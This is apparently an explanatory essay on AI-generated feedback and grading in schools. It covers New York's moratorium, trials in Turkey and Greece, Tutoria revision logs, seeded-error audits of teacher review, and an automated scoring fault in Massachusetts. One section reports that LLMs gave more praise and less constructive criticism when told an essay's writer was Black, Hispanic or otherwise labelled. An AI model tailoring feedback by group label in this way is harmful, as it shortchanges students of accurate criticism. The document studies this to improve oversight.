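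New York City has gone furthest in practice. On 2 September 2026 it announced a one-year ban on student-facing generative AI in its programmes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, affecting nearly 600,000 children. In the announcement, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani says that "Children need teachers and human connection in order to learn and grow." State Senator Robert Jackson also speaks of "the teacher who sees possibility before a student sees it in themselves".

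Parents did much to bring this about. The school system's first guidance, in March, used a traffic-light scheme that gave student use of AI a yellow light. Thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium instead, Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. The March guidance was already strict on one point. According to the local news site BK Reader, it stated that the "educator of record determines what a student knows" and that AI-generated data was only advisory. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, welcomed the guidance when New York City Public Schools (2026) released it, calling AI a tool to use wisely and saying that "teaching is always the human connection between educators and students".

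The September rules still let teachers use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade or to decide who moves up a year. They don't settle whether teachers may use it to write comments. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, which explains the rules to families, doesn't mention teachers who draft comments with AI, edit them and send them under their own name, though it does say that teachers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they produce. A rule based on the argument about reading students' work would probably have to cover such comments.

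### The trial in Turkey

The best-known experiment on this side of the debate tests what happens when teachers hand over part of their work to AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026), released in June, reports a randomised trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in fourteen private middle and high schools belonging to one chain in Turkey. It ran for ten weeks in spring 2025. Some teachers got a teaching assistant based on GPT-4o and adapted to the national curriculum, and some of that group also got weekly reminders with figures on their own use. The rest carried on as usual.

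Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn something for its own sake, fell by 0.11 standard deviations relative to the control group, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger among students whose teachers used AI heavily before the trial.

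Average achievement on external standardised exams did not change, but among students of lower-performing teachers, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Students of stronger teachers suffered no reliable harm and may have gained slightly. In Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, the weakest tutors' students gained the most. That tool suggested what to say next to a child during a conversation, whereas the Turkish teachers mostly asked for finished materials.

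About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the tool were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabuses. A much smaller share dealt with misconceptions or with adapting work to different students. The median conversation contained two prompts from the teacher, so at least half included no more than one follow-up. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026), Alp Sungu, the study's lead author, says that stronger teachers may treat the output as a first draft while weaker ones use it as it is. Sungu also suspects that lessons lost the teacher's "personal voice" and became more uniform and therefore more boring.

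These explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials that teachers made. Barshay explains that "lower-performing" refers to teachers whose students had lower marks before the trial, so part of the effect may come from the students. For example, AI-written exercises might have been too hard for struggling classes. A result for one subgroup is also less reliable than a result for the whole sample.

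Teachers in the control group were free to use other AI tools, so the trial compared a particular assistant with whatever teachers chose to do without it. Sungu thinks this comparison may understate the risk. The trial lasted one term, and Kirschner notes that many students scored near the top of the exams, which makes both gains and losses harder to see.

The trial did not test feedback, so it does not show that AI comments on students' work lower motivation. It supports the case for human feedback only by analogy. Students noticed some difference when their teachers delegated part of the thinking, although the course content was the same and average marks held up. The researchers also describe a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but has different incentives. Here the teacher saves time and the student bears any loss of quality. This applies at least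 as strongly to comments, since the student can't see how long the teacher spent on them.

Sungu does not conclude that schools should give up AI. In *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the fuller version of Barshay's column on FutureEd, Sungu says it would be a mistake to think that "AI is terrible and will ruin education". Sungu uses AI to build games and polls for university classes, but spends as much time correcting them as the AI saved.

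### Late comments, human mistakes and partial limits

The most serious objection to keeping feedback a human task is that human feedback is often late or missing. Copeland gives the example of 50 students who each write a 1,500-word essay and get 200 words of comments. For this one assignment in one course, the instructor has to read or write 85,000 words. Reading the essays at 225 words a minute takes about five and a half hours, and typing the comments at 40 words a minute without a pause takes another four. Wormeli (2026), in *Assessment and Grading in a Generative AI, Chatbot Classroom*, calls the time AI saves "a strong plus" for exhausted teachers.

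The Massachusetts union proposes funding schools so that teachers have time to give feedback. That would work, but it wouldn't help a student whose essay is due next week. A cheaper option is for the teacher to read every essay and write one page of feedback for the whole class. The teacher still learns from reading the students' work, and in Copeland's example saves up to four hours. However, students lose the individual comments, which are what Copeland most wants to protect. AI could draft those comments, and the teacher would still have read the essays. The arguments for human feedback support different arrangements, so a school has to decide which arguments it cares about most.

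Human comments can also be wrong or do harm. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi's *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996) combined hundreds of results that long predate LLMs. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. In Michigan, trained assistants said that the AI had caught mistakes they had missed. Students benefit from having a person to question only if they ask, and many are too shy or never see the marker again. The argument from testimony is about a good teacher with time to talk, and some students have never had such a teacher.

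Opponents of AI feedback also have to account for how soon school districts reconsidered their earlier bans. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by May 2023 and that Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has now returned to a ban, blocking all generative AI on student laptops and tablets. Students can still use AI on their own phones at home, but a ban of this kind does stop the school from presenting the AI's comments as its own, which is one of the things its supporters want.

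Partly limiting AI may address much of the concern. New York City restricts it mainly by age. In high schools, the city allows five pilot programmes for at most 50,000 students, with a trained educator supervising. Students can use Edia, which coaches them through maths problems step by step, for up to 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. They can use Quill, for reading and writing, for up to 15 minutes a week. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, adds that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are off limits in every grade.

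Age is a reasonable cutoff if the worry is about young children's relationships with adults. It fits the argument about authority less well, because Goldman's novice can be any age. A graduate student in a first statistics course is no better able than a 15-year-old to judge a comment on correlation.

Limiting AI by task fits that argument more closely. A school could let AI comment where students can check the result themselves, as with arithmetic or code that either runs or fails, and leave comments on reasoning and judgment to teachers. In the small course described in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), AI instead marked scanned answers against a supplied solution and flagged uncertain cases for people to review. This saves routine work, but New York forbids it, and the teacher no longer sees ordinary mistakes. Students in the course still wanted a teacher. Seven of the 18 who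 answered a survey said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong.

New York's advisory coalition of teachers, parents, students and experts will recommend in April 2027 what should follow the moratorium. The pilots will give it some evidence, but most students in them will use the tools for 15 to 40 minutes a week. In Eedi's trial, ten half-hour lessons were too few to raise scores on a broad maths test. By April the coalition will probably know more about whether teachers like the tools than whether students learn from them.

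## Whether teachers notice faulty AI feedback

When a teacher signs comments drafted by AI, the student is protected from a faulty draft only if the teacher notices the problem and changes it. In the experiment described earlier, even experienced tutors often went along with a wrong AI verdict. Research on working teachers suggests that a bad draft can get through either because the teacher misses the error or because the teacher sees it and leaves it in.

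### A wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers across Greece a short online marking task. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The screen attributed the mark at random to either a colleague or an AI grading system, but the researchers had chosen it, and it was always wrong. The 5 was too harsh for exercises with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2. The teachers then entered the mark they thought fair.

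The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. If a teacher left the 5 unchanged, the mark would be 3 points away.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Proposed mark too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if the mark was labelled as AI-generated. The raw difference is 0.20 points, which grows to 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjustment for the teachers' counties, subjects and backgrounds. The 22% figure repeated in press coverage is this adjusted difference divided by 1.38. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide (−0.63 to 0.41) and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the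 one for harsh marks.

The table also shows that teachers left much of the error in place regardless of who had supposedly made it. They removed only a little over half of the three-point error when a colleague's mark was too harsh, and well under half when a mark from either source was too lenient. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), which presents the study to a general audience, correctly reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates regardless of the source, but both rates were low. Some teachers may have been reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10. The AI label therefore made a moderate problem somewhat worse, and a school that replaced AI drafts with a colleague's would still have most of the problem.

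The Michigan teaching assistants said they found it easy to dismiss unfair criticism from the AI. The Greek teachers had more trouble doing so, at least when the criticism was an unfairly low mark. But they left a larger error when the AI's mark was too lenient, so the Michigan assistants' worry about an AI that wrongly approves weak work still looks justified.

It is much less clear why the label mattered. After grading, teachers rated the supposed grader on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimated how much of the label's effect each quality accounted for. In the harsh case, ability accounts for 73% of the effect and responsibility for 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the ratings overlap heavily. Their explanation is that teachers take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence.

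However, the paper's two accounts of perceived ability are hard to reconcile. In one passage, the AI label is associated with higher perceived ability, which is in turn associated with a larger remaining error. In another, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. If teachers thought the AI less able, and trusting the grader's ability led them to leave errors alone, the AI label should have reduced the error by this route. Adjusting for teachers' backgrounds might reverse the comparison, but a theory that depended on that adjustment would be fragile. The order of the questions is also a problem, because a teacher who has just left a student with a 5 has a motive to rate whoever proposed it as competent.

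The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who rated themselves as good with technology. The researchers advise caution here because the ranges for some of these groups overlap with those of their comparison groups. On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers' average belief that AI can grade fairly was 0.03 and their willingness to let it grade was −1.03, so teachers can evidently doubt AI grading in general and still leave an AI's mark unchanged.

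The experiment gave teachers a list of right and wrong answers, so anyone who read it could work out the fair mark. It therefore tested whether teachers would overrule a mark, but hardly tested whether they could spot a mistake. A teacher reviewing comments gets no such list and has to find the false sentence before correcting it. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make real teachers either more deferential or more independent. The task was a survey that took about seven minutes, with no student waiting for the result.

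### What teachers change in AI drafts

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from Tutoria, a platform that teachers in Brazil have used to give feedback on short written answers in subjects such as chemistry. The teacher first tags the student's answer, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An LLM (GPT-4 in early versions, DeepSeek-V3 later) then drafts a comment that fits the tags, and the teacher can send it, edit it or replace it. The logs cover 1,349 drafts and 117 teachers, some in controlled studies and some in ordinary classes.

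The 117 Tutoria teachers sent 77.8% of the AI drafts unchanged. The rate is close to the 76.4% for tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, although those tutors were told to revise drafts until they were satisfied. Fifty-seven of the Tutoria teachers never changed a draft, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds of theirs.

Some of the 57 probably read their drafts and never came across one they disliked, so it doesn't follow that half of the teachers weren't reading. The average teacher reviewed 11.5 drafts, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few teachers must have reviewed a great many and most only a handful. Someone who changes 22% of drafts on average has a 47% chance of leaving the first three alone. Because of the tagging, these teachers had also already read the answer and decided whether it was right, so the AI's feedback was unlikely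 to contain a verdict they disagreed with.

When teachers did edit the AI's drafts, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41. The drafts they left alone averaged 42. Borchers and colleagues also classified comments as "high-information" if they explained or suggested a strategy, and "corrective" if they contained little more than whether the answer was right or what the right answer was. About 60% of the edited drafts were high-information before editing, and 48% were afterward. In 13 cases, the teacher reduced the comment to a bare judgment.

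Students may be more likely to read a shorter comment, as the Michigan assistants also believed. But a struggling student may have needed the explanation that the teacher deleted, and the logs don't include what students did next. A few edits corrected problems with the AI's feedback. One teacher replaced the AI's congratulations with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete, another rewrote an English comment in Portuguese, and another added a warning about plagiarism.

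Teachers often describe their own reviewing in more reassuring terms. A high-school engineering teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) values the AI's quick first pass but adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions." That may well be true, but a log full of unchanged drafts would look the same whether or not the teacher had read them carefully.

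### How to interpret an acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of AI drafts that a reviewer sends on unchanged or nearly unchanged. Platforms can report it easily, but a high rate doesn't prove that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are careless.

Suppose that a share *e* of the drafts is faulty, and that the reviewer changes a share *d* of the faulty drafts and, as a matter of taste, a share *s* of the sound ones. The acceptance rate is then 1 − *ed* − (1 − *e*)*s*. The log gives only this rate, which is not enough to determine *d*. If 5% of the drafts are faulty, a teacher who fixes all of them and shortens 18% of the sound ones will accept about 78%, as in Tutoria. A teacher who misses every faulty draft and shortens 23% of the sound ones will also accept about 78%, but will pass on 50 faulty comments to students in every 1,000 drafts.

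Trends in acceptance rates are just as ambiguous. If acceptance rises from 70% to 90% over a term, the prompts may have improved, or the teacher may have stopped checking the feedback. Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement, since teachers may also accept feedback because they are short of time or because editing takes effort.

Seeded errors, which are mistakes planted to measure whether people notice them, give *d* directly. The platform plants errors in a few drafts, records which ones, and counts how many the teacher changes. The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors reached students. If a teacher catches 60% of the seeded errors and has corrected nine real ones, the batch probably contained about 15 real errors, six of which reached students.

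This works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. An experiment with people who weren't teachers shows how much the kind of error can matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying mistakes that real LLMs make.

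Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits, about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong row or column, and 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. In another table the figure was right, but confirming it required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% of participants judged it correctly.

If the teacher who corrected nine real errors also caught 82% of the seeded ones, and those were numerical slips, we would estimate that there were about 11 real errors and that two got through. But if the real errors were conceptual and the teacher catches only 31% of those, there were about 29, and 20 got through. The Munich comments contained both kinds. A teacher might quickly notice figures from the wrong table but approve the false claim that Spearman's coefficient needs continuous variables. A useful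 set of seeded errors would therefore include false explanations that read well, preferably taken from mistakes the model has already made in that course.

A test using seeded errors would also need a fairly large number of them. A teacher who catches ten out of ten could still be missing about a quarter of such errors in the long run, because a teacher with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of catching all ten. A school could pool results across teachers to learn whether the arrangement works, even if it can't judge individuals.

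Review time is a poor measure of how well people check AI output. In the emissions task, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Spending only a few seconds on an essay comment would be good evidence that a reviewer hadn't checked it, but spending a full minute would be weak evidence that they had.

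### The Massachusetts essay scores

A 2025 case is a rare public example of a teacher catching an AI's error. The Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's annual school tests, includes essays. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some preliminary scores didn't match the students' essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-read three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

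The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) then had its testing contractor, Cognia, investigate. They found a technical fault that had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and resolved it in early August. DESE said the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but its total of 1,400 essays averages nearly ten per district.

DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that in grades 3 to 8 a computer gives essays their first score, and trained scorers reread 10% of them. If the faulty scores were spread at random, this check should have reached around 140 of them. Neither account explains why it didn't expose the fault. One plausible reason is that 140 bad scores would have made up less than 0.2% of some 75,000 second readings, too few to noticeably change the average rate of agreement between computer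 and humans.

Crocker-Roberge suggests that having people score only 10% of essays may not be enough for high-stakes tests. Having people score more would help, and so would following up every large disagreement. A single essay that gets a 0 from the computer and a 6 from a person ought to stop the process, whatever the average is.

The Lowell teacher had advantages that a teacher approving AI feedback in the evening may lack. The scores came with the essays, the state had set aside a period for reporting problems, and a zero for a good essay is hard to miss, even for a student or parent. A comment that explains a grammatical rule wrongly is harder to spot. In the published account, one teacher noticed the problem, although 145 districts had affected essays.

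Texas, which also uses automated scoring for most of the written answers on its state test, has a similar but larger system that lets schools ask for a human to rescore an answer. Requests tripled in a year, and thousands of reading results improved after rescoring (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). These figures can't be turned into an error rate, because schools choose which results to query and two human scorers often disagree too. Schools also have little reason to query an essay that scored too high, so complaints are better at finding harsh errors than lenient ones. Lenient errors are left to whoever reviews the scores beforehand, and they were the kind that Greek teachers corrected least.

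### Patterns that single messages don't reveal

Teachers cannot see some faults even if they read every message carefully, because each message is acceptable on its own and the problem is which students get which kind of feedback. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) found that AI gave more praise to essays it was told Black students had written, according to a 2026 article in The Hechinger Report.

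Tan and colleagues asked four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3) for comments to help students revise 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They submitted each essay once with no information about the writer and then 12 more times with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". Since the essay stayed the same, any consistent difference had to come from the added sentence. They then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in the comments under one description than under another.

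Comments for students described as Black used more words such as "great", "powerful", "experience" and "our". Comments on the same essays for students described as White used more words such as "evidence", "claim", "specific" and "unclear". One model generated a suggestion that a writer think about how community service could empower "young Black leaders". Words typical of comments for students described as Black made up about 1.0% of the counted words when the prompt didn't describe the student, and 2.9% when it described the student as Black.

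The models' feedback also varied with other labels. They corrected English more and mentioned family and culture when students were described as Hispanic. They used the word "love" in feedback to girls. They suggested shorter, simpler sentences to students with a learning disability and focused on spelling for those described as low achievers.

Tan and colleagues conclude that several groups, Black students among them, got more praise and less constructive criticism. They inferred this from the vocabulary of the feedback and from reading examples. They didn't count the criticisms in each comment or test whether students revised worse. All four models are old, and current ones may behave differently. The effects were also smaller and less consistent when the prompt contained only a name associated with a group, rather than stating the student's race. So the risk is greatest where school software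 puts student records into the prompt, which its makers may do to personalise the comments.

A teacher reviewing the comment "Your personal story is powerful!" would have no reason to delete it, because it is a kind thing to write to a 13-year-old. The Learning Agency points out that a teacher who knows a student may reasonably choose, case by case, to lead with encouragement or concentrate on grammar. The models did so for every student with the same label. Teachers may also find such comments natural because they write them too. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students' work and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist.

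A single class produces too few comments to show the pattern. If 60% of comments to one group contained a specific criticism and 45% of comments to another did, detecting the difference reliably would take about 170 comments to each group, and even then the essays might differ in quality. A software company or school district can avoid both problems by copying the researchers' method of submitting the same essays under different student descriptions and comparing the feedback. It can also leave race out of the prompt, since including it seems unlikely to improve a comment on an essay. It is harder to decide whether to include labels such as "English language learner", because a teacher might want the feedback to take them into account.

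Teachers may also miss inconsistent feedback. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) points out that simple LLM graders often mark each answer with no memory of earlier decisions. Two students who made the same mistake can then get different advice, and a teacher who approves their comments an hour apart may not notice. Sorting the drafts by question, so that similar answers appear together, would make these differences easier to see.

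### Designing a better review

The Greek teachers saw the proposed mark of 5 before they had formed an opinion, and many of their own marks stayed close to it. Teachers could instead enter a mark, or one line on the main problem in the work, before the AI's draft appears, just as students in the hint-writing study committed to a view first. None of the trials described here has tested this on teachers.

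Tutoria comes close to testing whether marking first helps, since teachers tag the answer before the LLM writes anything, but its logs have no comparison group without tagging. Marking first protects against only some errors. A teacher may correctly decide that an answer is wrong, then approve an AI comment that gives a false reason why. It also takes more time, because the teacher has to read the work properly before getting help, though a supporter of teacher review would say that teachers should do this anyway.

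*Required reasons.* The emissions experiment suggests that the effect of asking reviewers to justify a decision depends heavily on which decision they must justify. Half of the participants only had to click "incorrect" when they thought the AI was wrong, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type the value flagged fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through.

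Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the adjusted analysis found no difference. This would be a bad trade for feedback on students' work, where a missed error probably does more harm than an unnecessary edit.

On most review screens, a teacher can approve a comment with one click but has to think and type to change it. A better screen would make the two take about the same effort. FeedbackWriter's empty comment box did something like this by making assistants act before any comment was sent. A screen could also have the teacher highlight the sentence in the student's work that the comment refers to before approving it, which is quick for someone who has read the work but harder for someone who hasn't. If teachers had to write a reason for each approval, they would probably soon start entering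 stock phrases like "looks fine".

Beck and colleagues recommend having some people judge the AI's output and others correct it. In a school, the teacher might only have to mark a sentence as wrong, and the software would draft a replacement or pass the comment to a colleague.

*Warnings and rewards.* The same experiment tried two simpler remedies. Some participants saw three wrong figures first, which might have made them more careful, while others saw three correct ones. This made no difference to how they handled the remaining seven. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. These were crowdworkers with ten tables to check, and a teacher with a year's experience of a tool may react differently to its mistakes. Still, a short demonstration of AI errors at the start of term is unlikely to be enough by itself. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher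 on the Greek study, told Monash Business School, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." Her team is developing a training programme that gives teachers practice in recognising how and when their judgment is likely to fail.

Among the 1,230 participants in the emissions task who had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier, the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The Greek teachers who deferred most to harsh AI marks were those who felt confident with technology. Both findings are associations within subgroups, and the two studies used very different people and tasks. But schools often ask their keenest users of AI to run a pilot and vouch for the results, and on this evidence they should ask a sceptic as well.

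Software can direct teachers' attention to the doubtful drafts. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* lists flagging uncertain, inconsistent or incomplete cases for a person among the requirements for a useful grading assistant. Flagging helps with errors the model makes with low confidence, but not with those it makes with high confidence.

Borchers and colleagues trained a program to predict from the text of a draft whether the teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, it picked out the edited one about 75% of the time, although the uncertainty is large. Such a program learns what teachers tend to change, which in Tutoria was mostly length, so it could become very good at finding long-winded comments without being able to detect false ones.

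A platform could regularly insert feedback drafts with deliberate errors during daily use, both to measure how well teachers catch them and to keep teachers alert. Real errors may be so rare that a teacher goes weeks without seeing one. If one draft in twenty were planted, teachers would have about 5% more to read.

If a teacher approved a draft with a planted error, the software would have to stop it from reaching the student, show the teacher the error and supply a correct comment instead. If that step failed, the student would receive a deliberately false explanation. Teachers should also know in advance that some drafts contain planted errors. Otherwise the first one they discover will look like a trap, and they may reasonably wonder whether the results will be used in their appraisal.

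Two trials relevant to these designs are listed on a public register of experiments, with no results posted yet. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and give them no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a one-sentence reason and some context from the rubric. Some of the AI marks would be wrong, so the trial could show whether an explanation helps teachers tell good advice from bad or just makes all advice more persuasive.

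*Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial in which 3,000 teachers mark the same handwritten work under different student names. One third of the teachers work without AI, one third have an ordinary chatbot, and one third have a trained assistant that is either fair or deliberately harsh. The trial should show whether AI advice reduces teachers' biases about names or adds to them.

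### Weaker tutors and weaker teachers

Every design above assumes that the reviewer is capable of recognising the error. Where the reviewer knows less than the software, AI help has had opposite effects in two trials. It raised results for the weakest tutors' students in Tutor CoPilot and lowered them for weaker teachers' students in Turkey. Neither trial measured whether anyone noticed faulty output, so the reasons for the opposite effects can only be inferred from how the trials differed.

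Some of the conflict comes from differences in measurement. Tutor CoPilot's clear gain was on a short test at the end of the lesson, while the Turkish loss was on external exams. On tests further removed from the lesson, Tutor CoPilot showed no clear gain and the Turkish trial showed a modest loss. The trials also defined "weaker" differently, with the American one using tutors' own ratings and the Turkish one using their students' earlier marks. Either subgroup result could also be partly due to chance.

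The AI also replaced different work for the tutors and the Turkish teachers. A new tutor chatting with a confused child has to improvise within seconds, and a suggested question will often be better than what the tutor would have typed. The Turkish teachers mostly asked for materials they would otherwise have prepared at their own pace. If Kirschner is right about what teachers learn from preparing lessons, the weaker ones had the most to lose by skipping it.

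Teachers also had much more to check than tutors. A tutor can read a one-sentence question in a moment, choose one of two others if they dislike it, and see from the child's next message whether it worked. To check a worksheet properly, a teacher has to solve every exercise and imagine where their class will get stuck. A teacher who skips this may not notice a problem until half the class fails, and by then it is hard to tell whether the worksheet caused it.

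*Verified, not generated* (2026) uses the term "judgement burden" for the demands that checking AI material places on university students. Checking takes subject knowledge, time and confidence, which weaker students have least of. Unchecked material should therefore help strong students most, while material a tutor has already checked should help weaker ones too. The same reasoning seems to apply to teachers. Tutor CoPilot's designers took on part of the burden by building experienced teachers' ways of responding to mistakes into the prompt and by limiting what the tutor had to judge. Teachers using the Turkish assistant had to decide for themselves whether a whole set of notes or exercises was any good.

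This can't be the whole explanation, because in the Greek results the teachers who deferred most to the AI's harsh marks had more education than the rest. A teacher may know enough to catch an error but still be unwilling to overrule a machine.

A trial could separate these explanations by giving the same teachers short suggestions during lessons in one term and finished materials in another, in random order. Both would contain deliberate errors, and students would take an external exam at the end of each term. Until someone runs this trial, a school with many inexperienced teachers has better reason to offer them short suggestions, which they can try out and drop, than to ask them to approve whole worksheets or long comments alone.

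## Whether students defer to AI feedback

If a teacher approves a faulty comment, or no teacher reads it, only the student is left to catch the error. Students say they are wary of AI. *GenAI vs teachers* (Buckingham Shum and Girdler, 2025) reports on a survey of 6,960 university students, half of whom had asked generative AI for feedback. Earlier findings from the same project showed high use and low trust. In laboratory experiments, though, people who ask an AI for an answer usually accept it, even when it is wrong. A student may prefer a teacher's comments and worry about what AI does to their learning, and still believe a particular AI comment, such as one about Spearman's coefficient.

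### What students say about AI feedback

In *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024), 457 students at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, rated AI and human comments on their coursework before and after learning who had written each. At first, the students saw no difference in quality or friendliness, according to EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024). When asked to guess the source, 274 of them (60%) were right, slightly better than chance. Once they knew, they lowered their ratings of the AI's comments or raised their ratings of the human's. Students who had guessed wrongly tended to rate the AI's comments higher, so many of them may have been favoring what they thought was the teacher's work.

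A follow-up, *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), supports the same conclusion. In it, 472 students received one comment from a teacher and one from an AI on their own work. Before learning the sources, most students credited the better comment to the teacher. In *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026), experts scored 979 comments against a rubric and found the AI's about as good as the humans'. The students' ratings mostly reflected how credible they thought the author was, and had much less to do with the experts' scores. This is more worrying than a simple bias against AI, because a student who rates comments by who wrote them will also overrate a poor comment from somebody they trust. The three papers come from the same laboratory, and the last two seem to use the same 472 students, so they shouldn't count as three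 separate confirmations.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, compared AI comments, human comments, and comments written by a teaching assistant and then improved by AI. The 91 psychology students generally found the AI and combined comments more useful and objective than the purely human ones. When the students learned the sources, only the pure AI comments seemed less genuine than before. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students preferred the better comments whether they were labelled as coming from an educator or an LLM.

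Students' doubts about AI also matter. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed first-year physics students at Virginia Tech before and after a two-session lesson on LLMs.

| Share of students who agreed that... | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy | 79% | 82% |
| over-relying on LLMs may make them dependent | 81% | 88% |
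| help from an LLM can give them false confidence | 58% | 88% |
| an LLM is more helpful than an instructor for understanding concepts | 29% | 5% |

Before the lesson, 56% disagreed with the last statement; afterward, 72% did. These students worried about dependence, false confidence and losing contact with teachers and classmates, but hardly at all about accuracy. A student with all of these worries could still believe everything an LLM wrote about their physics homework.

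The students used LLMs despite their doubts. Before the lesson, 60% used them at least weekly for hints and 50% for full solutions, and 53% said they got solutions from LLMs more often than was good for their learning. Most said that convenience (71%) or deadlines (65%) would be the likely reason. The survey was anonymous, and 53 students answered before the lesson but only 42 after, so some of the change may come from differences in who answered. Controlled trials, such as one in Estonia, could test whether such lessons change what students do as well as what they say.

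*An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (Ibitoye and Popoola, 2026) found that about 84% of the computing students had received incorrect or misleading answers, 61% worried about becoming too dependent, and 35% said they sometimes copied or relied on output without fully understanding it. The paper reports that 166 people completed these questions, but the percentages all match whole numbers of students out of 31, so the real number may have been much smaller.

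### What students do with wrong answers

In an early experiment, from 2023, students with a background in physics solved physics exercises, 27 with access to ChatGPT and 12 with access to a search engine. The ChatGPT group mistook nearly half of the solutions they produced with its help for correct ones. They pasted the exercise into ChatGPT in 42% of cases, while the search engine group did so in 4% of searches. ChatGPT was poor at physics in 2023, so students today would get far fewer wrong solutions, but they wouldn't necessarily read the solutions more carefully.

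A newer study found students much more cautious. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students at Duke University four GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice problems in mechanics and electromagnetism, two right and two wrong. The students said whether each solution was correct and how sure they were.

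The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One passage in the paper reverses this comparison, but the counts are clear. If anything, these students trusted the model too little, though several who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident about it.

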